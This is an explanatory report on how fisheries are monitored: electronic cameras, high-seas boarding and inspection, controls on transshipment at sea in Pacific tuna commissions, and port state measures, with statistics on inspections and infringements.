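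Privacy is a stronger objection to cameras than to VMS, because crews live as well as work on board. Craig Ellison of the seafood company Sanford called the program a "state surveillance system" that singled out one industry. Footage of legal fishing can also damage a company's reputation if it becomes public. The New Zealand Government (2026) says the bill it introduced in March 2026 would let officials share footage only for limited purposes, such as enforcement and research. The public could still request written summaries. These limits would protect crews, but outsiders could no longer check the reviewers' work against the video.

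The New Zealand Parliament's *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026) would also let crews throw back quota species if a camera or observer was monitoring them. On trips without an observer, the video would be the main check on the crew's count of the fish thrown back. In June 2026, Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) reported that the bill would not advance before the election.

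### Who requires cameras in 2026

Governments have moved fastest with fleets they license themselves. New Zealand's cameras recorded more than 37,000 fishing events between July 2024 and June 2025, and officials reviewed about 27 percent of the footage, according to Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*. The European Union is further behind. Its 2023 revision of the fisheries control regulation set January 2028 as the start date for cameras on vessels at least 18 metres long that pose a high risk of illegal discarding.

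Pew's *How much is enough* notes that the tuna RFMOs are at different stages with electronic monitoring. Several have adopted standards that specify what a system must record and report but do not require anyone to install cameras. The WCPFC adopted interim standards in 2024. ISSF's *Delivering on science while delaying monitoring for Pacific tuna fisheries* criticized the commission for making no progress at its December 2025 meeting on putting them into use.

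The WCPFC's scientific provider received no electronic monitoring data in 2025, according to Panizza and colleagues. It had previously received some from Fiji, French Polynesia, the Federated States of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Solomon Islands. New Zealand's government chose to submit crews' logbooks for 2025, even though cameras on the country's longliners recorded throughout the year. Reviewers had checked the logbooks against video, so scientists can trust them more than unchecked ones, but the figures still come from the crews.

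## Boarding fishing vessels on the high seas

A fishing vessel usually carries observers or cameras because its flag state, or a coastal state that licenses it, requires them. At sea, officers from another country can also board the vessel and inspect the fish, gear and logbook. They stay only a few hours and reach a small part of any fleet.

### The right to board another country's vessel

Articles 21 and 22 of the 1995 United Nations agreement make an exception to the flag state's exclusive authority on the high seas. A party that belongs to an RFMO may inspect fishing vessels in that RFMO's waters if their flag state is also a party to the agreement, whether or not the flag state belongs to the RFMO. Any country may board a vessel if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality.

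The exception allows inspection but generally leaves punishment to the flag state. If inspectors have clear grounds to believe a vessel has committed a serious violation and the flag state fails to respond or act, they may stay on board and have the vessel brought to port. Even then, the flag state can take back the case and the vessel at any time. Inspectors may use force only when their safety requires it or the crew obstructs them, and only as much as they need.

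The agreement directs RFMOs to set up their own boarding procedures. The WCPFC did so in 2006, the North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC) in 2017, and the South Pacific's RFMO for non-tuna species (SPRFMO) in 2023. The Antarctic body and the two North Atlantic RFMOs for non-tuna species also have boarding schemes, and ICCAT has one for eastern bluefin. The tuna RFMOs for the eastern Pacific and the Indian Ocean had none by 2024.

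Without a regional scheme, Articles 21 and 22 apply directly, but only between parties to the agreement. China has signed it but was not a party as of early 2023. Regional schemes therefore matter most for fleets like China's, which can be inspected under those schemes because their government belongs to the RFMO.

### From the radio call to the report

According to WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026), members often use boardings to follow up on risks that VMS, AIS, satellites or aircraft reveal. SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for High Seas Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2023) forbids discrimination in choosing vessels and directs inspectors to consider whether a vessel carries an observer and how its past inspections went.

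Under the SPRFMO measure, the patrol ship flies a special flag, identifies itself by radio and tells the captain that it intends to board. It must also notify the flag state as early as possible. Following a standard script, the patrol says that its inspectors will arrive in 5, 15 or 30 minutes. The crew could throw a bag of shark fins overboard in that time but could hardly empty a hold. The patrol also asks how much fish is on board, and of which species, before the inspectors see the hold.

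Once aboard, the inspectors ask for the licence, catch logs, records of transfers, charts and VMS transmission reports. They look through the processing area, freezers and gear, take photographs and talk to the observer if there is one. They must leave within four hours unless they find evidence of a serious violation. The captain gets a copy of an interim report and can add objections. The full report goes to the flag state and the secretariat within seven working days, compared with three at the WCPFC. If the inspectors report a serious violation, the flag state must promptly investigate it or authorize the inspecting country to do so.

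A captain who refuses a boarding must give a reason. The flag state must then order the captain to accept, unless safety at sea justifies a delay. If the captain still refuses, the flag state must suspend the vessel's authorization to fish and order it back to port.

### How often patrols board vessels

WCPFC members reported 169 inspections in 2018 and 157 in 2019. The number fell to 36 in 2020 because of the pandemic and had recovered to 134 by 2025. Seventeen members have signed up to inspect and registered 239 patrol vessels, but only a handful of these members carry out inspections in any year.

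| Flag | Vessels that fished in 2024 | Vessels inspected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 358 | 33 | 9.2% |
| Vanuatu | 56 | 4 | 7.1% |
| Taiwan | 498 | 35 | 7.0% |
| Philippines | 255 | 6 | 2.4% |
| South Korea | 146 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Japan | 381 | 1 | 0.3% |
| United States | 159 | 0 | 0% |

Across all flags, inspectors inspected 84 of about 2,100 vessels, or 4 percent. At that rate, the average vessel would be inspected once every 25 years. Some of these vessels probably fished mainly in EEZs, where the high-seas scheme does not apply, so the rate for vessels on the high seas is likely higher.

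Unequal inspection rates don't prove bias, because some fleets spend far more time on the high seas than others. In the North Pacific, 53 of the 66 inspections in 2025, or 80 percent, were of Chinese vessels, according to NPFC (2026). Chinese vessels also accounted for 81 percent of the fishing days. The WCPFC report does not give fishing days by flag, so it can't show whether the gap between China and Japan has a similar explanation.

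### Why inspectors' results differ

Since 2008, inspectors in the WCPFC's waters have noted infringements in 44 percent of their 1,421 inspections of longliners. The rate varies widely with the inspectors' nationality, as this table for all types of vessel shows.

| Inspectors | Inspections | Any infringement | Serious infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 66 | 77% | 20% |
| Australia | 77 | 77% | 14% |
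| New Zealand | 173 | 60% | 4% |
| France | 516 | 43% | 2% |
| United States | 606 | 31% | 15% |
| South Korea | 14 | 0% | 0% |

South Korea's inspectors made only fourteen inspections, too few to say much about them. But results also differ between countries that made many inspections. French inspectors noted infringements more often than American inspectors did, but the Americans noted serious infringements about nine times as often as the French. The two countries may have inspected different vessels, in different years, or they may disagree about what counts as serious.

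The North Pacific figures for 2025 allow a closer comparison, because most inspectors were inspecting the same country's fleet in the same season. Canadian and Japanese inspectors noted potential violations in 10 of their 38 inspections. Chinese, Russian and South Korean inspectors noted none in 28, although 21 of those inspections were of Chinese vessels. If every inspection had the same 10-in-38 chance of finding a potential violation, the chance of finding none in 28 would be about 1 in 5,000.

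So luck is a poor explanation, and differences in flag don't fully explain the results either. Some inspectors may have met different kinds of vessel, searched less thoroughly or let small faults pass. The figures can't show which of these happened, or whether the stricter inspectors were right. A fair test would be to have inspectors from two countries search the same vessel and report separately.

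The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. NPFC inspectors noted potential violations in 64 percent of inspections in 2021 and 15 percent in 2025. The drop could reflect more careful crews or a change in inspectors, since American inspectors carried out 32 of the 36 inspections in 2021 and none in 2025. The WCPFC has also seen fewer alleged infringements per inspection recently, and its secretariat says it cannot tell whether compliance has improved or inspections have become narrower.

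A high rate of infringements does not mean a high rate of overfishing. Vessel markings were the most common problem in the North Pacific in 2025. They accounted for five of the 21 potential violations, and all five were for details such as the width of painted letters. Of the 134 potential violations recorded there since 2018, three were for significant breaches of a catch limit or quota. Another 19 were for failing to keep catch records, which could conceal such a breach.

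### The 2022 confrontation near the Galápagos

In August 2022 the US Coast Guard cutter *James* approached a fleet of several hundred Chinese squid vessels near the Galápagos Islands. Fortune's *The real squid game* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes the encounter using accounts from the Coast Guard and unnamed US officials. The Americans boarded two vessels, but three others sped away. One of the three turned sharply toward the cutter, which had to manoeuvre to avoid being rammed. Chinese diplomats accused the Americans of acting improperly but gave no detailed account of their own.

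SPRFMO's *Final Compliance Report on Members and CNCPs (2021/22)* (2023) names the three vessels that refused boarding: the Chinese vessels *Zhou Yu 929* and *Pu Yuan 755*, and the *Yong Hang 3*, a refrigerated carrier registered in Panama. The secretariat treated the refusals as possible breaches of SPRFMO's 2015 boarding measure, citing the duties in Article 22 to accept inspectors and suspend vessels that refuse them.

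China replied that it was not a party to the 1995 agreement and had made a statement about Articles 21 and 22 when it signed. It had also set conditions in 2015, including that patrol ships appear on a register and give Chinese officials at least 24 hours' notice. It said that it had found no registration on SPRFMO's website and had received no advance notice, and that a boarding during the pandemic would endanger both crews. China added that the government had ordered the captains to refuse.

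The United States said it had told fisheries officials of its plans more than a year earlier and filed pictures of its inspectors' badges and flag. Its boarding team was vaccinated and wore masks and gloves. Both governments may be right about the paperwork, since a country can file documents that are never posted on a public website.

China's argument about the 1995 agreement looks weaker, because the secretariat was applying a measure that bound China as a member of SPRFMO. The demand for 24 hours' notice also goes well beyond Article 22, which requires inspectors to notify the flag state only at the time of boarding. With a day's warning, a crew could rewrite its logbook or move fish to a carrier.

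Panama suspended the *Yong Hang 3*'s authorization for about two months and sanctioned the vessel. SPRFMO rated Panama compliant but did not assess China's case. The United States proposed putting the two Chinese vessels on SPRFMO's blacklist, but SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment programme, reported that China blocked this by withholding consensus. A flag state that orders its vessels to refuse boarding can therefore also stop the RFMO from punishing them.

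At the same meeting, in February 2023, members adopted the new boarding measure. It addresses some of China's objections with a public register of patrol ships and a standard questionnaire now available in Chinese. It has no 24-hour rule, and it lists an unjustified refusal as a serious violation.

### Patrols in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Cutter crews conduct first high-seas boardings* (2023) reported the first inspections under the new South Pacific rules, off Peru. But SPRFMO's *Implementation Report* (2026) recorded no boardings between October 2024 and September 2025, and only four parties had registered to conduct them.

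Inspectors were much busier farther north and west. The NPFC had 66 inspections in 2025, its highest total so far, up from 53 the year before. They covered almost 11 percent of active vessels. The commission has recorded 13 refusals since 2018. In the western and central Pacific, Australia, France, New Zealand and the United States boarded vessels 31 times during a three-month operation and reported 39 potential violations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2025).

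Boardings take a lot of ship time. National Fisherman reported that a Canadian-led patrol of the North Pacific in 2026 made 30 inspections in roughly two months and found 52 potential violations, including misreported catch and discards. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) said that its cutter *Midgett* made eight boardings in 25 days and found three potential violations. These patrols had dozens of crew and averaged one boarding every two or three days. Aircraft on the Canadian-led operation surveyed 344 fishing vessels, but aircrews cannot inspect logbooks or freezers from the air.

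### What flag states do with the reports

In July 2026 the WCPFC's secretariat counted 59 alleged infringements from 2021 to 2025 that flag states were still investigating, some for more than two years. Another 39 were still listed as new.

An old case may have been delayed for good reasons, such as a vessel that has not yet returned to port, but outsiders cannot judge this because only governments and observer programs with an interest in a case can see its documents. In the North Pacific, even the secretariat can lose track of cases. Flag states emailed all their responses to the 2025 inspections instead of entering them in the shared system, and at least one did not copy the secretariat on its response to a serious violation.

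### What a boarding can show about quantity

Inspectors can check a captain's catch figures by comparing the hold with the vessel's records. If the records are honest, then:

fish on board = fish on board at the start + catch kept since − fish transferred or landed

The weight of fish on board is hard to measure because inspectors can't unload and weigh a frozen cargo at sea. They can estimate the space the fish fill and multiply it by the weight that fits in each cubic metre. If they judge that frozen fish fill 200 cubic metres at half a tonne per cubic metre, the estimate is 100 tonnes. If both numbers could be off by 10 percent, the true weight is between 81 and 121 tonnes. Records that imply 60 tonnes would be strong evidence of under-reporting, but 90 tonnes would be within the margin of error, so a captain could hide a tenth of the catch with little risk from this check.

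If the crew has gutted or headed the fish, inspectors must also convert the processed weight back to live weight, which adds more error. At its 2025 meeting, the WCPFC adopted a voluntary guide to estimating weight, along with guides to DNA testing and photographic evidence. Common methods should make inspectors' estimates easier to compare, but a partly hidden stack of frozen fish will still be hard to measure.

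Inspectors can check species more reliably. In 2025 they found North Pacific crews freezing small mackerel in the same trays as small sardines and recording the whole tray as sardine. An inspector who opens a tray can see the mackerel and photograph it as evidence.

Inspectors can also photograph the logbook during a boarding. The captain then can't lower those entries later without contradicting the photographs, and officials in port can compare the pages with what the vessel lands. But fish that the crew threw back leave no trace in the hold, so inspectors depend on the observer or the crew to learn about them. In 2025 and 2026, some inspectors found that catch reports did not match what crews told them about sharks the crews had caught and released.

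Suspicion that a vessel has under-reported its catch often doesn't lead to a formal case. WCPFC inspectors listed it among the problems that may not lead to one, and nobody has counted how often they noted it.

Even accurate estimates from every boarding would not give a country's total catch. Patrols choose vessels partly because they look risky, so if an inspected vessel under-reports by 20 percent, inspectors can infer little about the rest of its fleet. British Columbia's reviewers can generalize from a tenth of the hauls because they pick those hauls at random. A patrol could also choose at random from the vessels within reach, but it would then use more of its scarce ship time on vessels that nobody suspects.

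## Checking transfers of fish at sea

When inspectors compare a longliner's hold with its logbook, they need to know how much fish the crew has already passed to another vessel. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Transshipment Plays a Major Role in the Global Tuna Industry* (2024) estimates that about 27 percent of the 2018 tuna catch was transshipped, or moved to another vessel before landing. Most of these transfers took place in port, and only about 3 percent of the catch changed vessels at sea. Pacific longliners transfer a much larger share of their catch at sea.

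### Why longliners use carriers

Refrigerated carriers save longliners the trip to port. At ten knots, a longliner fishing 1,000 nautical miles from port would need more than eight days for the round trip, during which it would burn fuel and catch nothing. If a carrier collects the catch of ten longliners, one ship makes the journey instead of ten. *Identifying Global Patterns of Transshipment Behavior* (Miller, Roan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the fish also reach the market sooner. Carriers often deliver supplies and crew too, so longliners can stay on the fishing grounds.

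Quotas are hard to check after transfers at sea because a carrier mixes fish from many vessels. Suppose three longliners under different flags declare transfers of 40, 50 and 60 tonnes of bigeye to the same carrier. In port, officials weigh 170 tonnes, 20 more than the declared total. At least one captain has under-declared, but if the crew stacked all the fish together, nobody can tell which country's quota the extra 20 tonnes should count against. If the carrier unloads those 20 tonnes somewhere else first, the port weight matches the declarations and officials have no reason to suspect under-declaration.

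### Five checks on a transfer

The *Voluntary Guidelines for Transshipment* (2023), endorsed by members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 2022, set out how governments should control transfers of fish between vessels. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) still uses an older rule, its *Conservation and Management Measure on the Regulation of Transhipment* (2009). Both cover authorization, advance notice, observers and declarations, but the FAO guidelines also call for systematic comparison of transfers with landings.

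The WCPFC in principle forbids transfers on the high seas. Purse seiners, apart from a few small fleets, may not transfer fish anywhere at sea. Other vessels may transfer fish on the high seas only if their flag state decides that using a port would be "impracticable", which under the interim guidelines means that it would cause significant economic hardship and substantially change how the vessel has operated. The commission meant to adopt final guidelines in 2012 but was still working on them in 2026. Flag states have evidently treated the exception as normal. According to WCPFC's *Annual Report on Transhipment Reporting* (2026), 56 percent of the 3,143 vessels on its register had authorization in 2025, though only about 28 percent of those took part in a reported transfer.

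Both vessels' governments must notify the secretariat at least 36 hours before a transfer, but may let the vessels do so themselves. The notice gives the species, tonnage, date and approximate position. The secretariat then checks that both vessels are reporting by VMS and contacts the government of any vessel that is not. Under the FAO guidelines, the fishing vessel's government should also check the vessel's catch reports and tracking data before confirming that the transfer can go ahead.

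For transfers of frozen longline-caught fish, the observer must be on the carrier. The observer may board both vessels, and the carrier may take fish from only one vessel at a time for each observer available. This gives the observer a fair chance to count the fish being transferred. But the observer cannot see where the fish were caught or what the fishing crew threw back, because that happened earlier.

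Within 15 days of a transfer, each vessel must declare the weight and species of the fish, and the fishing vessel must also report where it caught them. Matching declarations are reassuring only if the two captains have no reason to agree on a false number. In the western and central Pacific, longliners from China, South Korea and Taiwan mostly transfer to carriers under their own flag, so one government is often responsible for both declarations.

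The FAO also wants both vessels to declare how much fish they had on board before and after the transfer. An inspector who later boards the longliner could compare the fish in its hold with the amount declared after the transfer. *Benchmarking Tuna RFMO At-Sea Transshipment Measures Against the 2022 FAO Voluntary Guidelines* (Robertson and Koehler, 2026) found that none of the five tuna RFMOs collects all of this information.

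The final check is to compare the carrier's declarations with the weight landed in port. Under the FAO guidelines, carriers should store each vessel's fish separately, behind nets or canvas or in labelled boxes, and keep a plan of the hold, which makes the comparison more useful. In the example above, officials could then weigh the three stacks and find out whose declaration was wrong. The WCPFC's secretariat cannot make this comparison because it has no information on landings.

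### What the Pacific records contain

The WCPFC received reports of 888 high-seas transfers in 2025, about 60 percent of the 2019 peak of 1,469. The table shows how much of the main longline species changed vessels this way.

| Species | Reported transfers in 2025 (tonnes) | Share of longline catch, 2024 | Share of longline catch, 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albacore | 12,929 | 16% | 25% |
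| Bigeye | 19,237 | 46% | 33% |
| Yellowfin | 24,126 | 32% | 37% |

The 2025 shares are provisional because the catch data for that year were incomplete. The 2024 shares may be somewhat too high because they include transfers in the eastern Pacific but only catches from the WCPFC's area. Even so, checking these transfers would cover a large part of the longline catch. It would also be easier to staff than putting observers on every longliner, because only 32 carriers received all the fish reported as transferred in 2025, from 463 fishing vessels.

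The WCPFC has required observers on these carriers since 2011, but it only began requiring the observers to report on transfers in April 2023. The Pacific Community, which holds the data, had observer reports for 25 of the 908 transfers that carriers declared in 2024, or about 3 percent. For the first half of 2025, it had six reports for 465 declared transfers.

WCPFC gives several possible reasons. The carrier may have had no observer, or the observer may not have written a report. Some reports may still be missing or waiting for data entry, and others may be impossible to link to the right declaration. Observers' reports are due within about four months, according to Robertson and Koehler, so those for 2024 should have arrived long before the commission compiled its figures in July 2026. The time allowed for submission is therefore unlikely to explain the missing reports, but a backlog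 of data entry could.

If observers were present at all 908 transfers, the evidence exists and somebody needs to find and enter it. If they were present at only 25, carriers have been ignoring the main safeguard almost completely. A list of observer placements for each carrier voyage would help show which is true.

Some of the reports that do exist may not be independent. The secretariat has found signs, some of them anecdotal, that some observers rely heavily on the vessel's record of the fish transferred. A report based on that record will agree with the captain's declaration even if the declaration is false. Sometimes an observer from the fishing vessel also acts as the carrier's observer, so two reports that appear independent come from the same person.

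Few of these problems lead to formal cases. Since 2016, the commission has opened 24 cases under its transfer rule, while vessels have reported roughly 10,000 transfers. Flag states found no infraction in 11 of the cases and imposed sanctions in six. Because there are so few observer reports, the low number of cases is weak evidence that crews followed the rules.

### Finding meetings that nobody reported

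Declarations cover only the transfers that captains choose to report. To find others, analysts look for vessels whose tracks stay close together for hours. The WCPFC's secretariat is testing a tool that flags two vessels if VMS places them within 100 metres of each other for at least eight hours. The tool leaves out meetings that match a declaration, as well as some low-risk cases, such as groups of Philippine boats that fish together. The secretariat sends the results to flag states with their quarterly reports.

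The eight-hour threshold avoids many false alarms, but a five-hour transfer would not trigger an alert. VMS data are also sparse, since a longliner on a four-hour schedule sends only two or three positions in eight hours. If the carrier reports an hour later and the pair are drifting at one knot, their reported positions will be almost two kilometres apart even though the vessels are tied together. The software will miss the pair unless it corrects for this drift.

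A second tool compares the position on a declaration with the nearest VMS report. For 2025 and early 2026, it found one carrier that had declared a transfer 193 kilometres from its nearest tracked position. Such a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an owner moving a tracking unit to another vessel without the change appearing in the secretariat's records. A third tool, nearly finished in July 2026, will compare the weight, species and location given in the different reports on a single transfer.

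Miller and colleagues mapped possible transfers worldwide from AIS data for 2012 to 2017. They identified 694 carriers and counted two kinds of event:

- An encounter, in which a carrier and a fishing vessel stayed within 500 metres of each other for at least two hours, moving at under two knots and at least 10 kilometres from a coastal anchorage. There were 10,233.
- Loitering, in which a carrier moved at under two knots for at least eight hours, more than 20 nautical miles from shore. There were 46,570 cases.

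Loitering by carriers is a useful sign of transfers because fishing vessels often broadcast no AIS, while carriers rarely stop broadcasting. Gaps of over 24 hours made up only about 2 percent of the carriers' time at sea in the data. But a carrier may also loiter while it waits for its next job. Counting encounters probably understates the number of transfers and counting loitering events probably overstates it, so the true number may lie between the two counts, which are far apart. The data are also incomplete, and include only 26 of the 80 Japanese carriers on the WCPFC's register.

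Nearly half of the encounters involved Russian fishing vessels, almost always inside Russia's exclusive economic zone and with a Russian carrier. Elsewhere, the fishing vessel and the carrier often had different flags. For instance, Panamanian carriers took part in 79 percent of the encounters by Chinese fishing vessels, so checking those encounters would require records from both governments. Fishing vessels that met a carrier on the high seas at least once did about 40 percent of all high-seas fishing, but this does not mean that 40 percent of the catch was transferred at sea.

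Vessel tracks can show that two ships met, but not whether the crews transferred fish, fuel, food, bait or people. If they did transfer fish, the tracks don't show the weight or species. No tuna RFMO regulates transfers of fuel and supplies, so officials usually have no record that could confirm that a meeting was for those purposes. Miller and colleagues could not test their method properly because the official records of transfers were mostly secret, and the few they obtained were poor or incomplete. An undeclared meeting is still a good reason to inspect the carrier's hold at its next port, while any fish are still on board.

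### The gap between the western and eastern Pacific

A longliner can catch fish in the WCPFC's area and transfer them farther east, in the IATTC's area. The WCPFC requires a declaration for that transfer but often cannot check it. Many vessels report to the Pacific islands' joint VMS, which passes their positions to the WCPFC while they are on the high seas in its area, but not while they are in the IATTC's. The WCPFC's secretariat then has no track to compare with the captains' reports of where the vessels met.

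This gap makes it easier to misreport where fish came from. A captain could report bigeye caught in the western Pacific as coming from the eastern Pacific, and the WCPFC would lack part of the vessel's track that might contradict the claim. The two commissions' areas also overlap, and governments can choose to apply the IATTC's rules there. If they do, the WCPFC may not receive the usual notices and declarations. The problem has probably grown, because reported transfers have become more concentrated in the central and eastern Pacific.

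WCPFC members asked the secretariat in 2023 to arrange data exchanges with the IATTC and other RFMOs. In July 2026 the secretariat was still working on this "as resources permit". PINA's *WCPFC moves to strengthen global fisheries cooperation and tuna data sharing* (2026) reported further steps in December.

### How the tuna RFMOs compare

Robertson and Koehler compared the five tuna RFMOs' rules with 59 provisions of the FAO guidelines and found that none met them all. The last two columns give the approximate shares of the monitoring and verification provisions that each body met. Monitoring includes VMS and observers, and verification includes checking notices and comparing records. CCSBT is the commission for southern bluefin tuna.

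| RFMO | Advance notice | Declarations due | Independent regional program for carrier observers | Monitoring | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAT | 24 hours | 5 days | Yes | 65% | Not given |
| CCSBT | 24 hours | 15 days | Yes | 65% | 45% |
| IATTC | 24 hours | 5 days | Yes | 55% | 35% |
| IOTC | 24 hours | 5 days | Yes, except for an Indonesian pilot | 55% | 20% |
| WCPFC | 36 hours | 15 days | No | 45% | 35% |

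These percentages measure written rules, which can differ from practice. The Indian Ocean pilot lets Indonesia use its own observers on wooden carriers. An independent review in 2025 found that the pilot fully met only 26 percent of its requirements and that observers' reports arrived an average of 72 days late. Members then raised the number of carriers in the pilot from 17 to 20.

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has the best solution to the mixing of catches from different vessels. Crews must tag every whole southern bluefin, and documents accompany the fish from capture through any transfer. An official can then trace a tagged fish to the vessel that caught it, even if the carrier has stacked it with fish from other vessels. Tagging is harder to justify for cheaper fish that vessels catch in much larger numbers.

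The WCPFC met about 75 percent of the provisions on sharing and publishing data, its best result. Outsiders can therefore see its missing observer reports more easily than they might see similar failures elsewhere. But its lack of an independent observer program is a weakness, since the other four RFMOs all have one.

### Ban transfers or check them better?

WCPFC members have argued for years about whether to ban transfers of fish at sea. In RNZ's *Non-profit calls for stronger action on illegal fishing and high seas transhipment* (2025), Glen Holmes of Pew said that some want a ban because a port is always fairly close in this region and officials there can see and verify the catch. Others, he said, think that observers on carriers already provide enough oversight.

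The second camp's argument is hard to accept while observer reports exist for only 3 percent of declared transfers. Its case on cost is stronger, since extra trips to port take time and fuel. Under the interim guidelines, governments should measure this hardship against operating costs or revenue, but flag states have mostly cited historical practice and noted the costs without making this comparison. It is therefore hard to say whether a ban would add a small expense or make some distant fishing grounds unprofitable. A ban would also increase Pacific island states' income from port calls.

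A ban would simplify the evidence needed, since officials would have to prove only that fish had moved, not how much. It would also help crews, because transfers at sea let captains keep people aboard for very long periods, which Miller and colleagues link to forced labour. But officials would still have to find illegal meetings. The fisheries body for the southeast Atlantic banned transfers at sea in 2006, yet Miller and colleagues found encounters and loitering carriers there years later. They could not tell whether any fish had moved.

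Better checks would cost the fleets less than a ban and could start with the 32 carriers. An independent observer or cameras on each one, separate stowage and a comparison with landings would address most of the weaknesses in the current records. These checks would not catch a longliner that meets an unregistered carrier, and a ban would not either without better detection. The stronger objection is that members have failed to agree even on modest changes. A working group set up in 2019 ended in 2024 without agreement on the main issues, and in December 2025 the commission put off reform for the sixth year in a row, according to ISSF.

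Islands Business' *High stakes in Port Vila as WCPFC Chair pushes for tuna* (2026) reported that the chair of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) sought a deal on transfers at the December 2026 meeting. Greenpeace wanted the commission to phase them out, according to Islands Business' *Greenpeace pushes WCPFC to phase out high-seas transshipment* (2026).

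## Inspecting vessels in port

A captain can refuse a boarding at sea and keep fishing, but somebody has to bring the catch ashore to reach most buyers. Ports are part of a country's territory, so its government can search a foreign vessel there, or turn it away, without the flag state's consent. If the captain does not cooperate, the government can stop the vessel from unloading. Port inspectors also don't need a patrol ship, and they can weigh the catch, while a boarding party could only estimate its weight.

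The main treaty on these powers is the Port State Measures Agreement. FAO's member countries approved it in November 2009, and it entered into force on 5 June 2016. It turned earlier voluntary guidance into binding minimum standards. FAO's *Parties to the PSMA* lists 85 parties. One is the European Union, so the agreement covers more than 100 countries. India, Brazil, Argentina and Malaysia are not on the list. Taiwan is also missing. It is not a UN member, but it has one of the main ports for foreign fish carriers.

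China did not join the Port State Measures Agreement until April 2025. *China’s accession to the port state measures agreement* (Qiyue, 2025) attributes the delay partly to fisheries laws that did not match the agreement and to a system that relied more on patrols at sea than on port checks.

### The agreement step by step

The agreement applies to foreign fishing vessels and the carriers that collect their fish. Under FAO's published text, each party must name the ports these vessels may ask to enter. A captain sends a request in advance, with details of the vessel, its licences and the fish on board. The agreement sets no fixed notice period, but the request must arrive early enough for officials to examine it.

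Officials can then check the vessel's licences, compare its track with its reported fishing grounds, and search RFMO blacklists. If they have sufficient proof that the vessel took part in or supported illegal, unreported or unregulated (IUU) fishing, they must refuse entry unless it is in distress. The main example of such proof is a listing on an RFMO blacklist.

A vessel refused entry leaves with its fish and may try another port. The agreement therefore lets officials admit a suspect vessel solely to inspect it and take other action, if this is at least as effective as refusing it entry.

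Once a vessel is in port, officials must stop it from landing, transferring or processing its fish, and from refuelling or getting repairs, in any of these situations:

- The vessel has no valid licence from its flag state.
- It has no valid licence from a coastal state that requires one.
- Officials receive clear evidence that the crew broke a coastal state's rules to catch the fish on board.
- The port state asks the flag state to confirm that the catch followed an RFMO's rules, and the flag state does not do so within a reasonable time.
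- Officials have reasonable grounds to believe that the vessel was otherwise involved in IUU fishing, and the vessel cannot show that it followed the rules.

After a boarding on the high seas, a flag state can leave an alleged violation open for years while the vessel keeps fishing. In port, the rule on flag-state confirmation reverses this incentive to delay, because the owner may be unable to sell the catch if the flag state doesn't respond. Port officials also need only reasonable grounds to refuse services, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. They must still allow services essential to the crew's health or the vessel's safety.

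The agreement sets no minimum inspection rate, but it requires each party to inspect enough vessels to achieve the agreement's objective. Each party must give priority to vessels that it has refused, that another country has asked it to inspect, or that it has clear grounds to suspect. Inspectors examine the fish, gear and documents, and the port state must send every result to the flag state. If inspectors find clear grounds to believe the vessel fished illegally, the port state must also notify the flag state promptly and refuse the vessel further use of the port. The port state does not have to prosecute, so the flag state may still decide whether the owner pays a fine.

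### What inspectors can verify at the quay

Port inspectors can weigh the catch, but they may miss fish left on board unless they watch the whole unloading and then check the hold.

Inspectors can also identify species, but for a large mixed catch they usually have to rely on a sample. Suppose a purse seiner lands 1,000 tonnes of tuna and the captain declares 60 tonnes of bigeye. An inspector picks 400 fish at random and finds 40 bigeye. If all the fish are about the same size, the best estimate is 100 tonnes, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 30 tonnes. The captain's figure is below that range, so the inspector has good reason to order a full sort. If the inspector had found 10 bigeye among 100 fish, the range would be about 41 to 159 tonnes, and the captain's figure would be plausible. The sample must also come from the whole hold, because fish stored together may come from the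 same school.

The weight landed is only a lower limit on what the vessel caught. Suppose a longliner catches 200 tonnes, throws back 10, transfers 110 to a carrier and lands 80. If the captain logs a catch of 140 tonnes, a transfer of 60 and no discards, the logbook total also comes to 80 tonnes left to land, so even a perfect weighing in port would not reveal the 60 tonnes of unreported catch.

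Inspectors normally cannot tell where a fish was caught by looking at it. They have to compare the logbook with the vessel's track, which they may need to request from the flag state. In 2020, Peru stopped relying on flag states for the tracks of foreign squid vessels by requiring the vessels to send six months of VMS data to its own authorities before entering port.

### Inspections and refusals in practice

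Countries themselves supply most of the evidence on how they apply the agreement. Sixty-one parties (77 percent) answered questions about their ports for FAO's *Results of the 2024 questionnaire for the review and assessment* (2025). They reported 13,867 requests a year to enter designated ports and 12,617 entries. The difference of 1,250 does not measure refusals, because captains can change their plans and some parties gave incomplete figures.

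The parties also reported 22,198 inspections, far more than the number of entries. FAO says this is mainly because some parties gave a figure for inspections but none for entries. The share of foreign vessels inspected, which is a better guide, averaged 49 percent across regions and ranged from 12 percent in Europe to 93 percent in the Southwest Pacific. Europe's share was the lowest even though its parties reported comparatively large numbers of inspectors and inspections.

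Refusals are much less common than inspections. Of the parties with measures for refusing entry to vessels involved in IUU fishing, 24 percent, or about a dozen, had ever used them. Between 17 and 25 percent of parties had refused the use of a port on each of the five grounds, most often on reasonable suspicion. These figures count parties, not vessels, so a party that has only ever refused one vessel counts the same as one that refuses ten a year.

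The agreement also requires parties to send every inspection result to the flag state, but only 61 percent said they did. If a port state does not share its results, officials at the next port may not know that anyone suspected the vessel.

FAO built the Global Information Exchange System (GIES) to solve this problem. By March 2025, about 30 percent of parties were using it and it held around 1,600 inspection reports, according to FAO's *Report of the fifth meeting of the Agreement on Port State Measures* (2025). About 2 percent of those reports recorded infractions, and refusals made up about 1 percent of the information. The vessel type was unknown for 27 percent of the vessels. The working group that reviewed the figures warned that they were incomplete because many parties did not use the system.

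Boarding parties in the WCPFC's waters have noted infringements in 44 percent of longliner inspections, a far higher rate than in port. Port inspectors may be less thorough, but patrols also often record minor faults and choose vessels that look risky, and vessels with something to hide may avoid strict ports. Governments could separate these explanations by having the same inspectors examine a random sample of vessels both at sea and in port.

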